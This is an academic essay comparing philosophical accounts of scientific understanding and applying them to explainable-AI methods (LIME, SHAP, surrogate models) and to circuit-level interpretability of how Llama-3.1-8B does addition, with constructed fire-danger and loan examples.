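Khalifa's verdict depends on how Priestley states his explanation. "The candle went out because the air was full of phlogiston" isn't even approximately true, but Priestley also believed that the candle went out because the air in the jar could no longer support a flame, which is true. Khalifa says that scientists like Priestley were on the right track but lacked "full-blown scientific understanding". That is fair if the question is why things burn, but it seems harsh if the question is why the candle in the small jar went out first.

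De Regt argues that scientists often gain understanding from theories and models that are unrealistic or even fictional. Philosophers must therefore, he concludes, either give up the idea that understanding requires truth or accept that in many cases, perhaps all, scientists do not understand what they study. He gives up the truth requirement and treats understanding as a skill rather than a kind of knowledge.

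The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because it ignores the possibility that a false model gives people some true beliefs about what depends on what. Grimm and Strevens can both say that the ideal gas model does this. De Regt is more convincing when he denies that he must count every believable story as providing understanding. The man who blames an arsonist for burning down his house has an explanation that makes sense to him, but a camera across the street would have shown no arsonist. His explanation doesn't fit what people could have observed, so de Regt can reject it too. De Regt disagrees with the others mainly about things that nobody can observe directly.

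In their review of Khalifa's book, de Regt and Höhl object to his view on historical grounds. Many successful theories have turned out to be false, so today's theories may too, and Khalifa would then have to say that we may still have no scientific understanding at all. Elgin had similarly objected that, if Kvanvig is right, science may someday yield understanding but hasn't done so yet, which she found implausible.

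Khalifa can answer by pointing to Newton's theory, which describes the planets' orbits extremely accurately. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun slowly shifts, and Newton's theory fails to explain about 43 seconds of arc of this shift each century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. But someone who used the theory to explain why Mercury speeds up as it approaches the sun would get nearly everything right. Einstein replaced Newton's theory but kept most of the dependences that physicists had relied on. If future physicists replace today's theories in the same way, they will probably keep most of the dependences that physicists rely on now.

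But this makes Khalifa's view depend heavily on what "approximately true" means. Newton's predictions were nearly right, but in Einstein's theory there is no gravitational force. Whether "a force from the sun explains the orbit" is approximately true depends on whether one judges it by its predictions or by whether such a force exists. Judging by predictions would bring Khalifa close to de Regt, while judging by what exists would make the historical objection a serious problem for him. The objection is less of a problem for Grimm, because the earth's path depends on the sun's mass in both theories.

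### How much disagreement is left?

Several of these disputes become smaller once people agree on what is being explained. In *Epistemic Value*, Riggs gave the example of a man who understands his wife very well but is wrong about a central event in her life. He thinks she fears water because of a boating accident when she was three. In fact, she fell off a pier when she was two, and her parents invented the accident to hide their negligence. Riggs concluded that understanding can survive a false central belief. Kvanvig replied that the husband understands his wife's psychology, in which the origin of her fear isn't central, but probably doesn't understand her life story.

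This is persuasive, and it also applies to a disagreement between Elgin and Strevens about predators and prey. The Lotka–Volterra model is a pair of equations describing how the numbers of a predator and its prey rise and fall together. It fits cheetahs and gazelles as well as starfish and molluscs, but it leaves out how each species reproduces. Strevens considers the model incomplete for this reason, while Elgin thinks the details would hide what the different pairs have in common. A biologist needs those details to understand why the gazelles in one park have declined, but not to understand why such different animals follow the same pattern.

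Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, notes that nearly everyone on both sides accepts that idealisations help scientists understand, and that an explanation must meet some standard of accuracy. She thinks philosophers should stop treating the truth requirement as the obvious starting point, because it gives them no reason to expect scientists to keep using the ideal gas law when something more accurate is available, or to use different models of the same thing for different purposes.

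Others, including Lawler and the philosopher Christopher Pincock, hold that idealisations help people reach an understanding but are not part of it. Potochnik objects that an idealisation has content of its own. Biologists who explain cooperation sometimes assume that a strategy spreads exactly in proportion to its success, although animals do not inherit strategies this way. She says this assumption conveys that the real system of inheritance does not prevent the animals from following the pattern. But if the explanation is good, that message is true, and it is very close to what Strevens thinks an idealisation conveys.

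Even with the explanandum fixed, the three accounts assess understanding differently. Suppose the question is why the earth keeps circling the sun instead of flying off in a straight line. A physicist in 1800 could say that the sun's gravity pulls it inwards and work out how the orbit would change if the sun were heavier. De Regt can say that she understood why, because she could reason with a theory that fitted the observations of her time. Grimm can say that she understood how the orbit depends on the sun, although she was wrong about how the sun affects the earth. Khalifa has to decide whether that mistake leaves her explanation approximately true.

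## Simplified explanations of opaque machine learning models, 2019 to 2026

People who work with machine learning also use simplified models, but these usually simplify another model, most often a neural network. A neural network is a calculation made up of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors on examples.

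### Why reading the numbers doesn't help

The developers of a network can look up every weight in it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, mentions networks with hundreds of billions of connections. Reading all the weights would explain very little, because what each one contributes depends on a great many others, and developers often can't say what a particular unit is for. They can therefore know exactly how the network calculates and still not know why it labelled a photograph "cat", or which change to the photograph would alter the label.

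Fleisher distinguishes this opacity from the kinds that arise because some companies keep their models secret and because many people lack the training to follow even a simple program. Publishing the code would solve the first problem, and teaching people to program would help with the second, but neither would help the developers of a large network. In Grimm's terms, they have a complete map of what depends on what, but they can't vary it in their minds.

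Suppose a fire service uses a network to give each day a danger score for grass fires. A developer who asks why today's score is so high wants to understand the model, while an ecologist who asks why grass fires spread on days like this wants to understand the world and hopes the network has found something she can use. Many scientists share the ecologist's aim. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, hope that interpreting such models will reveal new physical concepts. A fire officer may only want to know whether to trust today's score. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) separates this practical need from the scientific goal of understanding how a model works.

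### Fitting a simple rule near one case

A local surrogate is a simple rule that imitates a complicated model near one case. The best-known method for making one is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. Suppose the network uses only the number of days since it last rained and the wind speed. Today it has been dry for 20 days, the wind is blowing at 30 km/h, and the score is 60. LIME works roughly as follows:

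1. It makes up many days that differ somewhat from today.
2. It asks the network to score each of them.
3. It gives more weight to the days most like today.
4. It finds the simple rule that comes closest to the network's scores.

The rule has the form "score = a + b × days + c × wind". The program chooses a, b and c to make this total as small as possible:

sum over all the made-up days of: closeness to today × (network's score − rule's score)²

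The first four days in the table are equally close to today, so they count equally. The rule that fits them best is

score = 3 × days + 2 × wind − 60

| Days since rain | Wind (km/h) | Network's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 28 | 50.4 | 50 |
| 18 | 32 | 57.6 | 58 |
| 22 | 28 | 61.6 | 62 |
| 22 | 32 | 70.4 | 70 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The developer learns that, near today's conditions, another dry day adds about 3 points and another km/h of wind adds about 2. The last row shows the rule applied to a very different day. After 40 dry days with no wind, the surrogate gives the same score as today, but the network gives zero.

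For photographs, LIME greys out different patches and fits a rule that shows which patches mattered. Fleisher describes a network that was good at telling wolves from huskies. LIME revealed that the network relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs happened to be standing in snow. Anyone who saw this explanation would know not to trust the network to classify a husky photographed in snow.

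### Dividing a score among its causes

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. A popular method called SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. To apply it, the developer needs an ordinary day to compare with today. Suppose that on an ordinary day it has been dry for 10 days, the wind is 10 km/h, and the network's score is 10. Today's score is 50 points higher.

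She could change the ordinary day into today by changing the dry days first. The score would rise from 10 to 20, and changing the wind would then raise it to 60. If she changed the wind first, the score would rise from 10 to 30, and the dry days would add the other 30 points. Since neither order is more correct, the method takes the average:

| What changes first | Points from dry days | Points from wind |
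|---|---|---|
| Dry days | 10 | 40 |
| Wind | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, so programs usually estimate the average. They also usually compare a case with many past cases, not just one ordinary day.

Other methods measure how quickly the output changes when each input changes slightly. For an image, a program can colour in the most influential pixels to produce a saliency map. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network and gives each input a share of the output, so that the shares add up to roughly the whole output.

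These methods can seem to disagree. In the surrogate, a dry day counts for more than a km/h of wind, but the attribution assigns more points to the wind. Both are right, because the surrogate describes the effect of small changes from today's conditions, while the attribution compares today with an ordinary day. If the developer instead compared today with a windless day on which it had just rained, the dry days and the wind would get 30 points each. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that there is hardly ever just one explanation of a model's output. A fire officer who reads only "wind 30, dry days 20" can't tell what the numbers measure.

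### Páez on understanding without explanation

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, first published in 2019, Páez (2020) argues that explainable AI, the field that develops these methods, should aim at understanding and stop relying on the idea of explanation. An explanation in the traditional sense has to be true, and he thinks nobody can trace a deep network's output to the causal paths that produced it. But scientists gain understanding from models that are literally false, and he sees no reason users of a network couldn't do the same. He also thinks explanations need to suit the people who receive them. A physics student can hope to master the experts' explanations one day, but a doctor or parole officer who uses a network isn't going to become a computer scientist.

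Páez wants people to have objectual understanding of the model, and he thinks the best way to achieve this is with simple models that approximate the original. Like Grimm, he regards understanding why as a local form of objectual understanding. A developer who moves a slider for wind speed and watches the score change learns that the score varies with wind speed. But Páez denies that this is real reasoning about what would happen if things were different, because he thinks such reasoning requires some knowledge of how the model works.

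He compares two ways of understanding why an alarm clock beeps. One person knows that its owner set it for seven, and another knows that a circuit inside it has closed. Someone who knows only a network's purpose and which outputs go with which inputs is like the first person. That knowledge may be enough while conditions stay the same, but it doesn't let her tell whether the network will still work after they change.

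Páez is probably too pessimistic about true explanations. If swapping one small mark in an image changes a network's output, then the mark helped to cause the output, however complicated the network is. This explanation is incomplete, but it can still be true, like "the wiring caused the fire". Páez also still wants approximations to be as faithful to the original model as possible, with their limits stated. He therefore keeps much of the truth requirement, but applies it to approximations, which he does not call explanations.

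### Are surrogates like ideal gases?

Critics think the explanations that surrogates offer are worse than incomplete. Boris Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such methods give people "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they generate for an output may have had nothing to do with it. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should instead use simple models wherever these are accurate enough.

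Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection. In his version, a surrogate probably provides little understanding of the network because it calculates its output differently and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts both premises, and points out that nobody would need the network if a simple surrogate always agreed with it. But he denies that the conclusion follows. The ideal gas model also misdescribes how gases work and makes some wrong predictions, yet students who learn it understand gases better than they did before. Biologists even use a model in which bats reproduce asexually to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours.

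In his own account of understanding, which draws on Potochnik, Hills and Elgin, someone understands why a thing happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A surrogate can help because it is simple enough to follow and draws attention to one pattern in the network. It can also show what makes no difference. When LIME greys out the sofa behind a cat, it represents the sofa as having no influence. This is false if the sofa had a slight influence, but the user still learns that she can safely ignore it.

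Fleisher grants that a false model isn't an idealisation just because it is simple. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) asks whether LIME and SHAP meet the further requirements. Her example of a failed idealisation is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped.

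Sullivan considers several tests that a surrogate might have to pass. One is whether it gives the same output as the network for every input. A surrogate could pass this test and still give the wrong reasons for those outputs, so another test removes the inputs that are irrelevant according to the surrogate and checks whether the network's output stays the same. A weaker version of either test would require only a high probability of success. In a 2019 comparison, the best method agreed with the original model about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. In 2020, researchers showed that they could make LIME and SHAP hide the input that mattered most. Sullivan concludes that these methods are at considerable risk of failing as idealisations.

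Physicists are in a better position with the ideal gas, since the virial equation tells them what it leaves out and when this matters. The fire example allows the same thing, because I made up the network's scores from a simple formula, days × wind ÷ 10. The surrogate's error is therefore

network's score − surrogate's score = (days − 20) × (wind − 30) ÷ 10

This is tiny near today's conditions but −60 on the dry, windless day. The surrogate leaves out the interaction between dryness and wind. With no wind, the network's score is zero however dry it has been, but someone with only the surrogate would think dryness was dangerous by itself.

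Nobody has such a formula for a real network. Developers can query the network as often as they like, which is easier than experimenting on gases, and LIME gives a warning if it can't find a rule that fits reasonably well. They can therefore measure how often a surrogate goes wrong, but this doesn't show what it has left out or where it will go wrong next. The people who receive the explanation often know even less. A physicist knows that real molecules attract one another, but a fire officer may not even know that the rule on her screen is a simplification.

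Sullivan suggests using several methods together, since one may catch what another misses. In the 2020 study, a trick designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP. But someone would have to decide what to do when the methods disagree, and giving users several explanations can confuse them. She thinks this approach may be better suited to engineers checking a model than to the people the model affects.

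### Learning about the world from an opaque model

The ecologist would learn only about the network, even from a perfect surrogate. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main limit on the ecologist's understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon being studied, rather than opacity.

Scientists often use calculations without knowing how a computer carries them out. A climate model may have to multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which end the program starts from. It also doesn't matter whether someone runs Schelling's model of segregation on a computer or with coins on a board. At first, people lacked evidence that the preferences in the model affect where real people live.

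Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. The first, called deep patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicts 78 disorders, including schizophrenia. It did surprisingly badly with uncomplicated diabetes. Its designers suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests that the network relies on doctors' decisions as well as signs of disease. Sullivan thinks that the network can help identify what might be connected with a disease, but that researchers need further evidence to find out why patients become ill.

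Another network recognises skin cancer in photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so Sullivan thinks this network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The third network predicts from photographs on dating sites whether people are gay or straight. Its designers took its success as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones, and she concludes that it provides no understanding of why people are gay or straight.

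These cases show that the link matters, but opacity could still matter too. Critics of the third network could point to grooming only because they knew something about which features the network used. If dermatologists tended to photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, the second network might have learned to detect rulers, and its link to cancer would then be much weaker than it seemed. Sullivan accepts that people need a general idea of how a model works, and thinks saliency maps and similar tests can give them enough of one.

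Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart think people need to know much more. Anyone can describe multiplying the whole numbers up to 7 in a sentence, but nobody can describe what a large network calculates. They also think a general theory is missing. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels they had shuffled, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck", and the networks memorised the labels anyway. Yet when the labels are correct, such networks find patterns that also hold for new images, and when Räz and Beisbart wrote, nobody had fully explained why. Without such a theory, they argue, scientists often can't tell whether a network succeeds for the right reasons.

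Räz and Beisbart think how-possibly explanations, which describe only how something could have come about, give people at most a weaker sort of understanding, close to objectual understanding. Since this is much of what Sullivan claims for networks like deep patient, they disagree with her partly about what counts as understanding.

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan develops her view by treating these networks as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling what they are about. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, proposes comparing them with phenomenological models instead. Such a model describes only a regularity, like the rule about heating a sealed tin. If the comparison is right, it explains how a network could predict fires very well without showing the ecologist why they spread.

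### A reliable model and a faithful explanation

Scientists might hope to solve the problem by improving both the network and the explanation. If the network predicted fires perfectly and the explanation described the network perfectly, it would seem that the explanation must also describe fires. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this doesn't follow. They describe a chain in which each arrow means "approximates":

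explanation → model → phenomenon

Scientists test whether a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither test compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so passing both can't show that the two are alike. Even an account of a network's circuits, the parts that carry out identifiable steps, would only describe the network in more detail.

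Oh and Jin accept a weak reading of what the chain can support and reject a strong one. On the weak reading, a reliable model and a faithful explanation together suggest how the phenomenon might work and give scientists something to investigate. On the strong reading, they show how it actually works. Oh and Jin add that even to count as a serious hypothesis, the suggestion needs support from outside the chain. It might fit an existing theory, agree with evidence from something scientists already understand, or be open to an experimental test.

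Their argument rests on three cases. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label a patient's left and right sides. The maps were faithful, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. The saliency maps did not distinguish a marker from a cloudy lung, so people had to know something about X-rays and lungs to tell which one mattered medically.

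Testing a network at new hospitals won't always reveal that it relies on posture rather than lungs. Suppose that sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test. A network that relies on posture will then make the same predictions as one that relies on lungs, however many X-rays from those hospitals are added. An X-ray of a sick patient lying like a healthy one would distinguish the two networks. But researchers would have to arrange the pose or edit an image to show it, and they would first have to suspect that posture mattered.

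In the last case, the model's predictions are always correct. A shop assistant builds a display of cans with one can in the top row, two in the next, and so on. A program predicts the total by multiplying the number of rows by that number plus one and halving the result, so for ten rows it gives 10 × 11 ÷ 2 = 55. A faithful explanation of the program would mention multiplying and halving, but the assistant did neither. Another program might add the rows one at a time, as she did, and it would pass the same tests of reliability and faithfulness.

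Oh and Jin conclude that a scientist who happened to have the second program would be right about the process only by luck, so she wouldn't know how it worked. Khalifa could accept this argument. Kvanvig might say that the scientist understands the process anyway, since he thinks someone can understand a thing even if she is right about it by luck. But even he would have to admit that her two tests gave her no good reason to say that the assistant adds the cans row by row.

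Scientists can build causal assumptions into a network, for example by letting posture affect its output only through the lungs. Oh and Jin accept that this can help. But the scientists supply these assumptions about the world themselves, and the network may still compute each permitted step in a way they did not specify.

They think that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can still contribute to objectual understanding of the phenomenon. As in Kvanvig's account, the connections a person grasps can be merely probabilistic. The ecologist can learn that long dry spells and strong winds together go with grass fires. Explanatory understanding requires her to know what makes the fires spread, and she can't learn that from the chain. Khalifa would object even to the modest claim about objectual understanding unless the connection helped her explain the fires or test an explanation of them.

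The gap may be easier to close than the argument implies. Suppose the ecologist waters some plots of grass, shelters others from the wind, and finds that the network still correctly predicts how far a fire spreads. A faithful explanation of the network would then help her answer what-if questions about real fires. Grimm would say that she understands to some extent why they spread, even if she knows no more about combustion than his cook knows about the chemistry of onions. Oh and Jin can reply that her experiments are the outside evidence they asked for. Swapping the markers on the X-rays was an experiment on a network, and she has to do the same kind of experiment on the grass.

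## What each of the four accounts asks of an explanation of a model

A person affected by a model's output often has a narrower question than the ecologist's. Someone whose loan application failed wants to know why the model rejected it, and doesn't need to learn why people in general miss repayments.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant's debt divided by income is at most 0.4. (The example is constructed, and real credit models are more complicated.) An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, both in thousands, has a ratio of 0.5, so the model refuses him. The bank's staff can't see the rule. They fit a surrogate to the model's decisions near this case and get "approve if debt is at most 16". This is exactly right for people who earn 40, because 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4, but it can go wrong for others:

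| Income | Debt | Debt ÷ income | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.50 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 40 | 16 | 0.40 | Approves | Approves |
| 60 | 24 | 0.40 | Approves | Refuses |
| 30 | 16 | 0.53 | Refuses | Approves |

Kvanvig, Grimm, de Regt and Khalifa did not develop their accounts for loan models, so the requirements below are inferences from what they wrote about other subjects, except where someone has already applied their ideas to machine learning.

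### What would satisfy each of them

On Kvanvig's account, a loan officer could memorise the model's four decisions in the table without understanding the model. She also has to see how the decisions fit together. For example, the person with a debt of 24 gets a loan and the person with a debt of 20 doesn't, because the first person's income is high enough to make up for the larger debt. Once she sees this, she can work out that someone with an income of 100 and a debt of 40 would get a loan too. Kvanvig would not mind how she reached this view of the model, as long as it is true and fits her evidence. Páez, who wants people to have this kind of understanding of a model, cites Kvanvig for the view that only the central claims have to be true. The officer could still understand the model if she were wrong about when the bank bought it, but not if she were wrong about whether income matters.

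Grimm would ask whether the applicant can say what would change the decision. He could repay 4, bringing his debt down to 16. He could keep the debt and raise his income to 50, since 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. Or he could repay 2 and raise his income to 45. Moving to another part of town would make no difference. With only the surrogate, he would get the first answer right but think a pay rise would not help. Grimm would also want the applicant's information to come from a reliable source.

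Páez distinguishes an explanation, which has to give the actual reason for a refusal, from a statement such as "we would have approved you if you had owed 4 less", which describes a change that would have led to approval. Many people would be content with a letter containing that statement. On Grimm's account, the letter answers one what-if question, and the applicant needs to know how debt and income together affect the decision before he can answer the others for himself.

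Whether an explanation meets de Regt's demand depends on who is reading it. "Debt divided by income must be at most 0.4" and "you can owe up to 4 for every 10 you earn" state the same rule, but some people can reason only with the second. A reader passes his test if she can tell without calculating that a pay cut will hurt her chances, and that someone with twice her debt and twice her income will get the same decision. De Regt designed this test for scientists and their theories, and a lending rule is hardly a theory. The test fits lending rules better if it covers representations of any sort, as Kostić and Khalifa proposed for science. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, apply de Regt's idea to models in biology. They suggest that models with very many inputs may give scientists less understanding, partly because people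 can't reason about them qualitatively. The same concern would apply to a credit model with 300 inputs.

Khalifa would want evidence that excludes rival explanations. Suppose the applicant lives in the north of the city, and so does everyone he knows whom the model has refused. He suspects that it relies on postcodes. Someone who can query the model can change his application in three ways and compare the results with what each explanation predicts:

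| Change to the application | If the ratio explains the refusal | If debt above 16 explains it | If the postcode explains it | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give him a southern postcode | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuses |
| Cut his debt to 16 | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approves |
| Raise his income to 50 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Approves |

The last change excludes both rivals. But the rule "approve if income exceeds debt by at least 24" also gives the right decision in every row of both tables. Someone who thinks of this rule can exclude it by trying an income of 100 and a debt of 50, which the rule would approve but the model refuses. If nobody thinks of it, the evidence for the true rule is weaker than it looks.

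The tests also don't address regional differences in refusals. The model may still refuse more people from the north than from the south, because people in the north owe more relative to their income. "It doesn't use postcodes" is correct but doesn't explain this pattern, which someone investigating discrimination would want to understand.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, come close to Khalifa's demand. They argue that the outputs of explainable AI can help scientists understand things when used as part of a research process, and that these outputs should be testable.

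### Four cases that divide them

All four philosophers would be satisfied with a true, simple rule that the applicant has tested for himself. Their verdicts differ when the explanation lacks one of these advantages:

| What the person has | Kvanvig | Grimm | De Regt | Khalifa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right rule, from an unreliable tool | Understands | Doesn't understand | Understands | Understands minimally |
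| A true explanation too complex to use | Doesn't understand | Doesn't understand | Doesn't understand | Unclear |
| "Approve if debt is at most 16" | Wrong about something central | Understands how debt matters | Understands, until a case contradicts the rule | Understands a little |
| The right rule, on an expert's word | Understands | Understands | Understands | Understands less than someone who tested it |

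The entries assume that the person can reason with the explanation, except in the second row.

Unreliable tools are common enough to make the first case realistic. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that popular methods systematically give importance to inputs unrelated to what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose the bank's staff use a tool that often names the wrong inputs, but this time it reports the true rule. Kvanvig can say they understand the model, provided they had no reason to distrust the tool. De Regt's criterion sets no condition on where an explanation came from. Grimm would object that the tool could easily have named the postcode, and the staff would have believed that too.

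This disagreement matters less for people who can query the model. If the staff test the reported rule against rival rules, the tool's unreliability no longer matters on Khalifa's account, because the tests make the staff's belief safe. Grimm could accept this as well, since the tests would connect the staff reliably to the model. An applicant who receives one letter can't run any tests, so his understanding depends on the tool.

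In the second case, the model is a neural network that has learned the ratio rule, and the bank provides a printout of its 50,000 weights. The printout is accurate, but a reader can't see connections in it, vary it in her mind or reason with it. Khalifa's verdict is harder to work out. An auditor might use software to compare the printout with several altered versions and safely conclude that it is the correct one. She would then have good evidence for a very detailed explanation without being able to say how a pay rise would affect the model's output. Khalifa can reply that she doesn't believe the explanation itself, only that whatever the printout contains is correct. This reply is plausible, but it makes understanding depend on what a person can take in, which is much of what de Regt wanted to establish.

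The surrogate is false only if someone applies it too widely. "People who earn 40 can have a loan if they owe at most 16" is true, and all four philosophers could accept it as an explanation for the applicant who earns 40. If the rule doesn't mention that it covers only people who earn 40, the reader will think that income is irrelevant. De Regt has to reject this unrestricted rule once anybody notices that the model approves loans for people who earn 60 and owe 24. But if all the bank's customers earn about 40, it may be that nobody notices.

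Páez supports the use of surrogates with the case of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge collapsed. The engineer can understand the collapse even though Einstein's theory has replaced Newton's. But the error in Newton's theory is far too small to matter to a bridge, while the surrogate gets the decision wrong for some applicants. The example is a good argument for surrogates that have tiny errors or come with a statement of where they work.

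When an applicant learns the true rule from an auditor and takes it on trust, only Khalifa rates his understanding lower for that reason. The applicant's belief is safe, like that of the patient whose doctor told her what caused her ulcer, but comparing explanations isn't what made it safe. Khalifa would probably still let us say in ordinary conversation that the applicant understands why the model refused him. But he could deny that a regulator who knew no more than the applicant understands the refusal. That seems right, because a regulator is supposed to check the auditor's work.

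In this example the bank could meet all the demands together by stating the rule in plain words, letting applicants try other incomes and debts, and publishing the tests that excluded postcodes. This is easy only because the model follows a short rule. The developers of a large network have to find out what it does, and looking inside it gives them a kind of evidence that they can't get from queries.

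### How one language model adds

Some researchers try to identify a network's circuits. Addition is a good place to look because people already know the right answers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

A language model turns each word or number into a long list of numbers, which it changes layer by layer before predicting the next word. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama works out which month is six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February in later layers. It uses the same method for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The model doesn't move six places round a circle of months, though that was a natural guess, because earlier researchers had found that its lists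 for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order.

The model represents the total by its positions on several dials at once. On a dial with T places, the number n is at the angle

angle = 360° × n ÷ T

so numbers that differ by T share a position. This is what happens to 6, 8 and their sum on five of the dials:

| Places on the dial | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of 14 | Numbers below 50 that share 14's position |
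|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Every even number |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34, 44 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 14 only |

There is also a dial with 100 places, but it isn't enough by itself because 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart on it and are easy to confuse. They are on opposite sides of the dial with two places. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons that deal with odd and even sums, neighbouring answers gained probability at the expense of the right one.

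The researchers located the addition by copying parts of the model's internal state from one question to another. For example, they took the part that carries the month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April". If they had found the right part, the answer would change to December, two months after October. This worked more than 95% of the time when they copied the state just before a set of neurons in layer 18, and far less often when they copied it just after. The model therefore seems to combine the month with the number of months at that point.

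They then copied totals between different kinds of question. When they put the total from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without interference. In the other direction, the total from "six months after August" made the model answer an ordinary sum with 14. Swaps from months to sums worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never produced the name of a month. The extra 100 makes sense if the model relies on the dials, because 14 and 114 sit at the same place on every dial.

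In one part of layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total there, do most of the computation that part contributes to addition. With these neurons switched off, the model's accuracy at ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. With the others in that part of the layer switched off instead, accuracy was still 86%. Most of the answers lost in this second test involved two large numbers, so the researchers suspect that they missed some neurons. The 28 neurons also depend on the rest of the model, which was working normally in both tests. Earlier layers have to pass them the numbers, and later layers have to produce an answer.

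Feucht and colleagues did not find out how the model turns 14 into February. They also didn't study questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", and they warn that other models may work differently.

### How much of the behaviour does a circuit cover?

A figure such as 86% is one way to say how much a circuit explains. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant* (2026) uses another, which compares the circuit with both the whole model and a badly damaged one:

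faithfulness = (circuit's score − damaged model's score) ÷ (whole model's score − damaged model's score)

The score measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. With invented scores of 1 for the whole model, 0.2 for the damaged one and 0.8 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness would be (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 75%. To test a circuit, the researchers replace the activity of the neurons outside it with their average activity over many sums. They don't change the first 16 layers or the parts that move information between words, so even a perfect result would not mean that the circuit can add without those parts.

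The measure shows whether researchers have found the right neurons, but not whether they have described them correctly. Two people could agree on the neurons and disagree about whether they work like dials. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested a description more directly. They studied three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that each represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines several dials with a straight line that records the number's size. In GPT-J, an older open model, they replaced the inputs to the important neurons with values calculated from their formula. The model then did about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs.

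They could not find the step that turns two helices into the helix for the sum. They suspected that the models use a rule from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

To use this rule, a network has to multiply a quantity that depends on one number by a quantity that depends on the other. Feucht and colleagues later found something like this in Llama. Each of its neurons multiplies two signals, and in about 17 of the 28, the two signals came from different addends when the question was about months, weekdays or hours. This fits the suspected rule but doesn't establish it, especially because the signals did not separate this way for ordinary sums.

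### What someone who knows the circuit understands

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss Llama's addition circuit and whether the model understands addition. They think it does to the extent that a sound circuit controls its answers. The verdicts below address a different question, whether a researcher who knows about the circuit understands the model, and are inferences from the four accounts.

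A circuit is very close to what Grimm means by a map of dependences. The month and the number of months determine the total, and the total determines the answer, just as dial Z sets S and S sets X on his kind of map. Anyone who queries the loan model can change only its inputs. Feucht and colleagues could also change something in the middle:

| What happens to "four months after March" | Total | Expected answer |
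|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 7 | July |
| Someone sets the dials to 6 | 6 | June |
| Someone copies in the total from "6 + 8 =" | 14 | February |

The second kind of change generally moved the answers as the map predicts, although the researchers had to set the dials about ten times as strongly as the model does. Someone who knew only which questions lead to which answers could fill in the first row, but not the other two. So Grimm has good reason to say that the circuit improves a researcher's understanding, even one who could already predict everything the model writes.

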